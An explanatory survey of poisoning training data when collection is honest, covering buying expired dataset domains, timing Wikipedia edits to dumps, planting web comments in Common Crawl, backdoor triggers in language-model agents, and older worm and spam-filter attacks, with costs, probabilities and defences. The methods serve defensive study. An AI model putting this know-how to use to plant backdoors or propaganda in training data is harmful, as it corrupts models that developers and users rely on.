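# Data poisoning when collection is honest: hostile sources and the limits of dataset provenance

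## What does it mean for faithfully collected data to be poisoned?

Data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, photographs with captions, or, for the language models behind chatbots, enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some control over the result. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first poisoning attacks to work on computer-worm detection in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008. Both kinds of system learn from material sent by strangers, including the people they are meant to stop.

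An attacker can poison a model without breaking into the place where a company keeps its data. Suppose that at 14:02 someone inserts a false claim about a medicine into an online encyclopedia article. At 14:05 a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies of them, saves the article. At 14:20 a volunteer undoes the edit. The saved copy still contains the false claim, even though it matches exactly what the website sent at 14:05. If the copy ends up in a training set, the model learns from the false claim as it does from any other sentence.

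*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could make malicious edits to Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, or buy lapsed web domains to control content that datasets already list. In both cases, the data could be poisoned even though everyone who handled them did their job properly.

### From a web page to a model

Several steps lie between the article and the model, and different people control them.

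Data come from a source, which here is a web page but could also be a user, a sensor or the environment in which a software agent acts. A website's owner can change its pages, and on many sites visitors can too, by editing them or adding comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) study comments planted across the web. They assume an attacker with only an ordinary visitor's access, who cannot access the training code, the dataset or the model and cannot influence which pages a crawl reaches.

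The collector may be the model's developer or an outside supplier such as Common Crawl, which publishes very large copies of the web. A dishonest employee of the collector, or an intruder, could save something other than what the site sent. Someone on the network could also alter a page in transit if the connection is unencrypted, a case that Carlini and colleagues leave out of their study. Once the copy is in storage, anyone who has or steals permission to overwrite it could change it.

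Raw crawls make poor training data, so developers run them through a curation pipeline that extracts the text from each page, filters out what looks like junk and removes duplicates. Someone who could edit the filters could let chosen material through. An honest pipeline discards some planted text by accident, but it can also make the rest harder to detect. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer* that normalising and deduplicating data may remove the surface oddities that would have revealed the tampering.

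During training, the developer could use data other than what it declares. An intruder could change the model's parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning and treats as a separate attack from data poisoning.

The person who edited the encyclopedia at 14:02 took none of these later steps. Graf and colleagues observe that, in their own attack, site owners decide whether strangers can post, crawl operators and developers decide what gets copied, and developers decide what the filters keep. The attacker can only put text on a page and hope that it is copied and kept.

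### Altered stores, lying collectors and hostile sources

A little notation keeps the possible failures apart. Write W(t) for what the source serves at time t, C for the collector's procedure and D for the dataset that comes out:

D = C(W(t))

Collection is faithful when C records exactly what the source served the collector at the time of collection, t, and the collector does not tamper with the data. A real crawl reaches different pages at different times, so each item has its own t. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes tools that website owners install to feed machine-generated text to crawlers. A crawler that saves this text has collected it faithfully, even if a human reader would have found something else at the same address.

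Bad data can then arise in three ways. First, someone may alter the stored data after the collector produces C(W(t)), so that training uses a different file. Standard security tools apply here, such as the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes and that nobody can feasibly forge. If anyone alters the file between collection and training, the fingerprints taken at those two points will differ.

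The collector may lie by running some other procedure and presenting the result as C(W(t)). A developer can similarly lie about what went into a model. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) describes a scheme that lets an outsider check a developer's account of its training data. He notes that the data may still contain manipulations even if the check succeeds.

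Or the source may be hostile. An attacker changes W into W′ before time t, the collector runs C as it should, and the store keeps the result intact:

D = C(W′(t))

Only a hostile source can poison a dataset that everyone has handled honestly. This poisoning is also hard to detect because, as the equation shows, D exactly matches what the source served. If someone alters the store or the collector lies, D no longer matches, and in principle a comparison with what the source served would reveal the mismatch. Detecting a hostile source would instead require comparing W′(t) with W(t), the article as it would have stood at 14:05 without the attacker, and usually nobody has a copy of W(t).

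The US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies point out in their guidance *AI Data Security* (2025) that a web crawl has no original, vetted version that anyone could hash. A hash is more useful when somebody saved a good copy before the attack. For example, some datasets are lists of web addresses that each user must download afresh, and a hash of the first download will reveal if a page has changed since.

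A source is hostile if an attacker can write or influence its content before collection, whatever the owner's intentions. An encyclopedia with scrupulous staff is hostile in this sense because strangers can edit it. Much of the open web also qualifies, which fits the conclusion of the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, that any large dataset may contain adversarial content. Hostility is a matter of degree, since a page that an attacker can control for eighteen minutes is less exposed than a domain the attacker owns.

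### Why good records can describe bad data

Provenance is the record of where data came from, when it was collected, who handled it and how they changed it. A provenance entry for the encyclopedia article might give its address, the time it was collected (14:05), the name of the crawler and every later step of extraction and filtering. All of this could be true, but the entry would still omit the edit at 14:02 because it happened before the record began.

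The word "integrity" is partly to blame for confusion about what such records can do. The NSA guidance takes its definition from a US intelligence lexicon, which gives the term two senses. In general, integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because of their origin and history. For data in motion, it is the degree to which people can verify that the data have not changed unexpectedly. Faithful collection and careful storage provide integrity in the sense of "unchanged", but they don't establish that the data are trustworthy.

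The same gap appears in policy work. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) finds that existing practices such as access controls, continuous monitoring and encryption could address many of the risks to AI data, but that poisoned training data call for filtering that existing measures do not capture well. This is roughly what one would expect from the notation above, since access controls and encryption protect C and D, and an attacker who works on W does not need to bypass them.

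### An attacker surrounded by honest people

Carlini and colleagues assume that the maintainers who publish lists of addresses, the curators who publish stored copies, and the people who write and run download tools are all honest and do not help the attacker. The attacker is relatively unskilled, has little money, and has no inside knowledge, only the public list of addresses. For datasets of captioned images, the attacker cannot rewrite the captions or add addresses to the list. The attacker can only change what a small number of addresses serve at some point before somebody downloads the content.

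The attacks also assume that users do not compare what they downloaded with what the maintainer originally saw, and that a curator needs some time to notice a malicious change. If either assumption is false, the corresponding attack becomes harder or fails, which is why the paper's defences target both.

Carlini and colleagues assume that intermediaries are honest in order to isolate the role of the source, without claiming that this is always true. They separately discuss maintainers whose systems are broken into and who send different data to different users, and they propose public logs as a remedy. A real attacker might well combine methods. But if poisoning succeeds when every intermediary is honest, vetting the intermediaries more strictly will not stop it.

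### What the attacker can hope for

Hershkovitz sorts poisoning by its aim. Some attackers want to make a model worse overall. Others want it to produce particular wrong outputs, such as the false claim about the medicine, without changing its other outputs. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a phrase, a pattern of pixels or a hidden element on a web page.

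Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, give a definition for AI agents, models that act by clicking, typing or calling other software. Let o be what the agent currently sees, π* its normal way of choosing actions and π† the attacker's. An agent with a backdoor then behaves as follows:

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains the trigger

π(o) = π*(o) otherwise

The attacker produces this by supplying training examples in which the trigger occurs together with the unwanted action. The second line of the definition makes backdoors hard to find. A tester who does not know the trigger will almost always observe π*, so the model can pass every routine test. But the attack works only if the trigger appears again once the model is in use. NIST notes that, among attacks on predictive models, only backdoors require the attacker to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

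### Errors, bias and prompt injection

Large models cope fairly well with the ordinary falsehoods on the web. Carlini and colleagues contrast this tolerance of random noise with the effect of adversarial noise, a tiny amount of which can be enough to cause a mistake the attacker has chosen. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas a poisoner can make every planted example push the model toward the same mistake.

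Bias is harder to distinguish from poisoning, because it also skews the data in a consistent direction. If most articles about a profession describe men, a model will learn that pattern without any attacker. Poisoning differs in that somebody chose the distortion, but the text alone may not reveal this. A careless editor and a malicious one can type the same false sentence, and the model will learn the same thing from both. The distinction matters mainly for defence, because a poisoner, unlike a bias, can adapt by downloading the filters that developers publish and rewriting the planted text until it passes.

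The NSA guidance also distinguishes poisoning from drift, the gradual divergence between the world and a model's training data. As a rule of thumb, it treats slow changes in performance as a sign of drift and abrupt changes as a sign of an attack. This may help detect attacks meant to cause general damage, but it is a poor guide to backdoors, which don't change ordinary performance until the trigger appears.

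Prompt injection is the attack most easily confused with poisoning, since both can begin with hostile text on a web page. In prompt injection, the text contains instructions that a model already in use reads and follows. If the edit at 14:02 had inserted a hidden command to AI assistants, an assistant that read the article at 14:10 might have obeyed it. An assistant that read the article at 14:30, after the volunteer had removed the command, would have been unaffected because the attack never changed the model itself. But if the page had been copied into training data at 14:05, the cleanup at 14:20 would not have helped a model trained on that copy.

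Boisvert and colleagues name this persistence as the key difference, but they also show how an injected command can have a lasting effect. Developers sometimes let one agent browse real websites and train a second agent on a record of the first agent's actions. If the first agent follows an injected command, the record will contain the bad action alongside the trigger the attacker put on the page, and the second agent may learn to repeat that action.

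## How does poison enter a web dataset that was collected faithfully?

An attacker must control a page when a collector copies it, and hardly anyone controls more than a tiny part of the web. Researchers have measured three ways around this. An attacker can buy web addresses that a dataset already lists, edit Wikipedia shortly before somebody copies it, or leave comments on a huge number of pages and hope that a few get through.

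### Buying addresses that a dataset already lists

Many large image datasets are index datasets, which hold web addresses with captions or labels but not the images. Carlini and colleagues say datasets are distributed this way because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION published in 2022, lists more than five billion captioned images. The images would fill several hundred terabytes.

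The maintainer of such a dataset visits an address at time t, records the caption and publishes the list. A user visits the same address at time t′, sometimes years later. In the meantime, whoever controls the address can change what it serves, even though nobody can alter the published list. In split-view poisoning, an attacker makes such a change, so the user receives W′(t′) instead of the content the maintainer saw, W(t).

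An attacker could change what a listed address serves by breaking into the website or putting pressure on its owner. Carlini and colleagues studied an easier way, which is to buy expired domain names. A domain name, the part of a web address such as example.org, is leased and has to be renewed. When the holder stops paying, anyone can take over the lease and serve anything from the old addresses, including the ones on the dataset's list. Criminals were already buying the lapsed names of defunct banks and of sites that hosted widely used JavaScript code, in order to exploit the trust that people and programs still placed in them.

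To find out how many listed images an attacker could reach this way, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain name in ten datasets, in May 2022 and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that the name no longer existed. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale in August 2022. They left out names held by squatters, who keep lapsed names for resale, because buying from them is often slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by listed images per dollar and worked out what $1,000 would buy.

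| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
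| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but even a new one can have some. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which together cost less than $1,000 to buy. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the list of image links, so the domains they collected first had time to expire.

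Even a small budget buys control of many images, because some lapsed domains hosted a great many each. At Google Domains prices from July 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Carlini and colleagues chose 0.01% because earlier poisoning experiments had often succeeded with about that much. The attacker cannot change the captions, but can read them in the public list and buy domains hosting images whose captions mention the subject they want to target.

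### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain only affects people who download from it after the purchase. A laboratory that downloaded all of LAION-400M in 2021 and kept the images is unaffected by a domain that changed hands in 2023. If everyone worked from old copies, the attack would have little practical effect.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three with the most listed images and three chosen at random, and logged requests to them from August 2022. They received about 15 million a month. Some came from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets, so the researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the listed images under their control, including at least one from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images.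 For CC-3M, 64 of the 2,401 internet addresses that had requested images met both conditions.

The order of the requests supports this reading of the logs. Most of these visitors fetched the images in the same order as the dataset's list. That order is random, so it is hard to think of another reason to follow it. Some went through the whole list in a few hours and others took weeks.

The researchers counted more than 800 downloads in total that they could have poisoned. They give the period as six months in one place and describe twelve months of logging in another, so the monthly rate is uncertain by a factor of two. The count is probably low, because people rarely download the billion-image datasets whole. They more often fetch a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which would fail the 90% condition. The count also misses users who spread a download over several machines.

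Nobody received poison from these domains. The server returned a "not found" error for every image request, so a download tool would skip the image, as it would have if the domain had stayed unregistered.

The researchers also checked whether somebody had already tried the attack by looking for domains that had changed both owner and images since the dataset came out. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images they found one, and it belonged to a squatter who served an advertisement in place of every picture. They found none in LAION-400M, but the search there was harder. By August 2022, 183 million of its 408 million images, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains, differed at least slightly from the originals, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of those domains. With nearly half the images changed for ordinary reasons, a small number of malicious changes would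 be easy to miss.

### How well the domain figures have aged

Domains expire and are resold all the time, so the table above reflects the market in 2022 and the $60 figure reflects 2023 prices. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) provides more recent data on how many listed images still download. It covers a crawl of addresses from DataComp, another very large image index. By early April 2026, the crawl had tried 371.8 million addresses and fetched a file from 76.1% of them.

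The missing 23.9% includes images that an attacker could not replace by buying an expired domain. A picture can disappear because its owner deleted it or because the server blocks automated visitors, and in both cases the domain still has an owner. In CC-3M, about 12% of images could no longer be downloaded in 2023, but only about 1% had been on expired domains the year before. The age of a page also seems to explain little of the loss. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) used the Internet Archive's records of when DataComp addresses first appeared to compare those that failed with those that still worked, and found the two groups roughly alike.

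Index datasets are still in use. LAION withdrew the original LAION-5B after people found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material, and replaced it with Re-LAION-5B, which is also a list of addresses. The replacement has about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 images from a filtered version and had to test each address first because so many were dead. *Theia* (2026) also encountered dead addresses in Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs. Its makers publish only the addresses because of copyright and bandwidth.

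Buying lapsed domains has become a business. Compare the Cloud's *Expired Domains Have a Criminal Afterlife* reports estimates from Infoblox, a security company, that buyers re-register about 65,000 domains a day as soon as they expire, and that such domains made up nearly 20% of all newly observed ones in the first half of 2026. Infoblox sells protection against such domains, and its figures cover the whole market, with no breakdown for domains that appear in datasets. More competition might raise the price of a useful domain or put it in a squatter's hands. It also means that strangers already control many old addresses, whether or not they know that a dataset lists them. None of this work repeats the count of buyable images, so it doesn't show whether $60 is still the price.

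Hash checks defeat the attack, though at the cost of throwing away pictures that changed for harmless reasons.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

In the example of the false claim about a medicine, the edit at 14:02 got into the copy at 14:05 by luck. Frontrunning poisoning depends much less on luck. It suits sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can change a page for only a few minutes before somebody notices.

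Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and instead publishes complete copies, called dumps, which developers use for training. Wikipedia text made up more than 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an influential 2018 Google language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a later and more varied collection.

When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia's dumps in 2022, they started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several jobs ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, and the full dump took nearly a day. An attacker who knew the date therefore still had to work out when a particular article would be copied, since one near the start of a block might be copied many hours before one near the end.

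The jobs ran at almost the same pace every time, however. Let t₀ be the moment when the current dump starts, which Wikipedia's operators publish, and tᵢ the moment when it reaches article i. Then:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

If the previous dump reached an article nine hours after starting, the next one will probably do the same.

Wikipedia does not publish tᵢ,prev, but it can be estimated from the public edit history. Suppose the last dump includes an edit made to an article on Monday but misses the next edit, made on Thursday. The article must have been copied between those two edits. Edits to neighbouring articles narrow the interval, because each job copies its articles in order. If the dump includes an edit to an earlier article in the block, the job reached the present article after that edit was made. If the dump misses an edit to a later article, the job reached the present article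 before that edit was made. Carlini and colleagues drew a straight line through these intervals for each job. On average, the estimate was 27 minutes from the farther end of the interval. Their forecasts for the next dump were mostly right to within about 30 minutes. The predicted times tended to be too late, because each dump ran slightly faster than the one before.

An attacker also needs to know how long a bad edit lasts. The researchers estimated this from existing edits and made none of their own, because they considered it unethical to vandalise articles. They looked through edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for those whose comments contained words that editors use when they undo a change, such as "revert" or "rv". They assumed that each of these undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two.

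About half of the bad edits lasted no more than five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day. These figures make Wikipedia look safer than it is, because they leave out false statements that nobody ever noticed, and because the method underestimates how long a bad edit lasted if it was made earlier than the one the method identified.

### Where the 6.5% comes from

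An attacker who can place an edit within about an hour of the copy, on a site where a third of bad edits survive for an hour, should succeed fairly often. Carlini and colleagues made a stricter calculation. An attempt can fail because the edit comes too late, after the dump has passed the article, or because it comes too early and an editor undoes it in time. Let t̂ᵢ be the predicted time for article i, and let a be a fixed shift that the attacker applies to every prediction, for instance to make every edit 20 minutes early. The true time lies somewhere between a lower limit, tᵢ(low), and an upper limit, tᵢ(high). Over N articles, the expected share of successful edits is at least:

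A(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − p(t̂ᵢ + a, tᵢ(high))] × [1 if t̂ᵢ + a ≤ tᵢ(low), otherwise 0]

Here p is the probability that an editor undoes the change between the moment of the edit and tᵢ(high).

The formula uses the earliest possible copy time to decide whether an edit was in time and the latest to decide whether it survived long enough, and both choices count against the attacker. Suppose the dump copied an article at some unknown moment between 14:00 and 14:40. An edit at 14:10 counts as a failure, even though the copy may have been made at 14:30. An edit at 13:50 counts as in time, but it has to survive until 14:40, even though the copy may have been made at 14:01. The researchers tried many values of a, and the best gave 0.065, which means that an attacker who made one well-timed edit to every English article would get an estimated 6.5% of those edits into the dump.

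An attacker could not edit every article, because Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans addresses that misbehave. The researchers say these measures would probably keep an attacker well below 6.5%. The limits matter less to someone targeting a handful of articles, and the figure is then better read as a chance of about one in fifteen for each attempt. The calculation assumes one attempt per article, but a persistent attacker could repeat the edit after each reversal or wait for the next dump.

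The same analysis of 35 other language editions gave results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of them were easier to poison than English. A smaller edition takes less time to copy and changes less between dumps, so its timing is steadier. Low results can be misleading, however. Edits in the Slovak and Slovenian editions are so infrequent that the intervals become very wide, and a formula that assumes the worst of both limits then gives a low number whatever the real risk. Multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. For example, Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

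Wikipedia's dump process has partly changed since then. In January 2026 its operators stopped producing mid-month dumps and introduced a new kind of export, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a public engineering ticket. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes the new exports as coming from a separate table of page contents, so timings from the old jobs may not apply to them. But the engineers have no plans to move the file containing the current text of all articles off the old system. For that file, the main change is that an attacker gets one chance a month instead of two, while a poisoned dump remains the newest one for longer.

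Some developers may not use the dumps. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia data to companies, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners in January 2026. It offers monthly snapshots and a live feed of every change. A developer who follows the feed receives both the bad edit and its reversal, which helps if the reversal arrives before training starts.

### Shuffling the order or waiting a day

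The attack works because the attacker needs to control a page for only a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to lengthen that time.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. An attacker would then know the day an article would be copied but not the hour, and would have to keep a bad edit in place for most of the day to be sure it entered the dump. If bad edits last 2.5 hours on average and the dump takes 24, a given edit would be present when its article is copied about 2.5/24 of the time, so random order would protect about 89.5% of articles.

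That leaves more than 10% exposed. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 6.5% for Wikipedia with no defence, because the 6.5% is a lower bound that counts every doubtful case against the attacker, whereas the 10% is a plain average. A fairer figure for the undefended site is the 32% of bad edits that last more than an hour, so random order might cut an attacker's chances by about two thirds. This estimate assumes that the attacker gives up after the first reversal, but an attacker with a supply of fresh accounts could keep restoring the edit throughout the day.

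The more thorough defence is for Wikipedia to hold each article's copy for a set period before releasing it, and to apply any corrections that trusted moderators make to the live article during that period. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a one-day wait would reduce the share that gets through from half to a tenth. The corrections have to come from trusted people because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good material from the copy.

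Waiting helps only if somebody notices the edit. An attacker can choose obscure articles or languages with few moderators, or write something that looks reasonable. The 10% of bad edits that last more than a day would also get through. Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the problem and the proposed defences, and the researchers acknowledged the vulnerability.

### Leaving comments across the web

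Wikipedia makes up a small part of the text that language models now learn from. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection of training text, while Common Crawl's copies of the web supply 97%. Common Crawl doesn't publish a list of pages that an attacker could buy in advance, and no single group moderates the pages it copies. Graf and colleagues asked whether automatically posted comments could still get into Common Crawl.

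Their method, which they call HALFLIFE, estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that one attempted injection ends up in the final training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

To estimate the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release for the code of known comment systems and found it on 3.4%. To estimate the second, they took saved copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with their own short questions and answers of about 37 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers use to separate a page's text from its menus and layout. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

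The third probability is the product of three filters. Rules about things like document length, odd symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that the text was English, and 47.1% of what was left passed a classifier that scores writing quality:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

Putting the stages together gives:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and does not explain the difference, which is too small to affect the argument.

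The 0.13% is low mainly because most pages have no comments. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the training set is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final collection, a number that Graf and colleagues take from earlier work on backdoors, an attacker would have to go through about 190,000 pages and comment on the roughly 6,300 that allow it, which commenting software can do.

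Several of the assumptions favour the attacker. The 3.4% includes many pages that accept comments only from registered users. In the paper's breakdown by platform, about 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. If the attacker used only those, the overall estimate would fall to about 0.03%. The breakdown lists more pages with comments than the researchers report scanning in total, so the 23% is a rough guide. Graf and colleagues also acknowledge that websites may have defences against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page.

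The estimate also doesn't account for moderation or time. The researchers put their text where real comments had already survived long enough for Common Crawl to copy them. A real attacker's comment might be deleted within the hour, or the crawler might not come back for months. The researchers posted actual comments only to copies of WordPress, the most common platform, running on their own machines with anonymous commenting switched on. The posts went through and later appeared in the extracted text. This confirms that the mechanism works, but a test site with default settings is only weak evidence of how often live sites would let such comments stand.

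The survival rate through the filters has firmer support, at least for this one curation pipeline. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which versions had passed, but survival hardly improved. A likely reason is that the filters evaluate the page as a whole, so when a good article has one bad comment under it, the result depends mostly on the article.

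Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more data than Wikipedia contributes. An attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to affect that much, so the figure for 250 documents is a better measure of the threat.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues tested advertisements as a way to poison web datasets and found that they do not work for text, even though an attacker can pay an advertising network to place material on thousands of websites whose owners never see it beforehand.

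Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, without running the code that fetches advertisements. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. Nearly 93% were empty containers, and none held a text advertisement. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, as some other crawlers do, the slots filled up. But about 76% of the advertisements appeared in a separate frame that the browser isolates from the rest of the page, so their words did not become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was either links that Google generates when a slot is empty or stray bits of code. The researchers did not test sponsored articles and other advertisements that a site's owner approves, which do appear in the text but are harder to place in large numbers.

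Many developers now also use a language model to rewrite web text into cleaner prose during curation. Graf and colleagues took pages with planted text that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, while strings of random characters survived in about 1%. When the planted text paired a harmful answer with a trigger, the harmful content survived in 70% of cases but the trigger in only 6.7%.

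Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters but poorly against propaganda, because it is meant to change the words and keep the meaning. For a false claim in a comment, adding this step would lower the probability of inclusion from about 0.13% to 0.09%.

### What each route demands

| | Expired domains | Wikipedia edits | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
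| Control | Everything an address serves, for as long as the attacker pays | The text of an article, until an editor undoes the change | A few dozen words on somebody else's page |
| Timing | Any time before the victim downloads | Shortly before the copy | Any time before a crawl, if the comment stays up |
| Knowledge | The public list of addresses | The dump schedule and edit history | Where comments are open |
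| Estimate | At least 0.01% of LAION-400M for under $60 a year, at 2023 prices | 6.5% of English articles, with one edit to each | 0.13% of pages tried |
| Done live | Bought domains and logged requests, but served only errors | Nothing | Nothing, apart from reading public pages |

The estimates cannot be ranked against each other because the domain figure is a share of a finished dataset, the Wikipedia figure is a chance per article, and the comment figure is a chance per page, including the many pages that have nowhere to comment. The domain figure is the best supported, since the researchers bought domains and watched people download from them. The other two depend on simulations of what editors, website owners and crawlers would do.

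The routes suit different attackers. Someone who wants a particular picture to appear under a particular caption can read the list and buy the right domain. An attacker trying to change what a model learns about one drug or one politician might prefer to edit the relevant Wikipedia article. Someone who posts comments has little control over where the text ends up, but can reach the ordinary web pages that make up most of a language model's training data.

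Poisoned comments on unmoderated pages are the hardest to defend against with the methods above. A hash can expose a swapped picture because the maintainer saw the original, and a waiting period can catch a bad edit on Wikipedia because editors are looking for it. But a comment can sit for years under an old blog post that nobody moderates. Every crawl will find the same text, so the hash will match, and waiting longer won't help because nobody is there to remove the comment.

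## What changes when the data come from users, sensors or an agent's own actions?

The attacks on web datasets all require the attacker to alter a document, such as an image, an encyclopedia article or a comment thread. But models also learn from records of what people and machines do: which emails arrive, which answers users like, what a sensor measures, what happens when a software agent clicks a button. An attacker can poison these records just by behaving in a certain way while the data are being collected. If someone puts a heater next to a thermometer, the thermometer will correctly measure the heated air, and its log will be accurate. Knowing which device each reading came from will not reveal the heater, though it may help to limit the damage.

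### Worms and spam

Security researchers met this problem early because their systems had to learn from attacks. In the 2000s, they built systems that caught samples of new worms, which are programs that spread by sending copies of themselves to vulnerable computers. The systems used the samples of each worm to work out a signature, a set of byte strings that a network filter could use to recognise later copies.

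Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, attacked one of these systems, Polygraph. One of its learners builds the signature from the strings that occur in every captured sample. A worm's author can exploit this by adding junk strings that do nothing. Suppose there are α junk strings and each copy of the worm contains any given one with probability p. Some of them will turn up by chance in all s samples that the learner has caught, so the learner will include them in the signature. Later copies that lack any of those strings get past the filter. The expected share of copies that the filter misses is:

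F(s) = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

The exponent, α·p^s, is the expected number of junk strings in the signature, and the filter catches a new copy only if the copy contains all of them. With 400 junk strings, p = 0.99 and 100 samples, about 146 junk strings enter the signature and the filter misses about 77% of copies. Newsome and colleagues calculate that such attacks could let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise stop it at 0.5%.

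Every sample in this attack is a real worm with the correct label. Other attacks on Polygraph put harmless traffic into the pool of worm samples, which a defender can prevent by monitoring a machine closely enough to confirm that each sample exploits it. Such monitoring does not stop this attack, because the junk strings arrive inside real worms. Newsome and colleagues call this learning from a malicious teacher, and one remedy they suggest is to train on samples that the attacker did not produce. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, a later slide presentation, gives lower bounds on how long any algorithm of this type takes to find a good signature when an adversary is present.

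Spam filters have a similar weakness. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail:

score(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

In a hypothetical training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, the word "subcontractor" occurs in one spam email and ten legitimate ones. The word's spam score is about 0.09, so it makes a message look more legitimate. An attacker then sends 100 emails that contain the word, and the victim correctly marks them as spam. The score rises to about 0.91 (before SpamBayes smooths it). Legitimate emails about subcontractors are now more likely to go to the spam folder.

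In a dictionary attack, each email contains tens of thousands of common words. When such emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack emails are so long. At 2% of messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

A more selective attacker might want to stop a company from seeing a rival's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some words in the bid, such as the rival's name and products, and sends the company spam containing them. In tests on 20 target emails, guessing 30% of the words changed the spam filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

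Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the filter with and without each new message and rejects messages that worsen the filter's performance. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary email without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not identify the emails aimed at a single bid, because the bid had not arrived yet and the harm did not show up on the test messages.

### Votes as training data

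Chatbot users can often mark an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and some providers use these votes to retrain their models. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores. Newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the votes directly.

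One of these, KTO, works with single votes. Let x be the user's prompt, y the answer, and f the vote, which is +1 for thumbs up and −1 for thumbs down. Let π be the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference copy. Training tries to minimise:

loss = 1 − σ(f · β · [r(x, y) − z₀]), where r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference copy, β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A thumbs up makes the loss fall as the answer becomes more likely, and a thumbs down makes it fall as the answer becomes less likely. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or why the user voted as they did.

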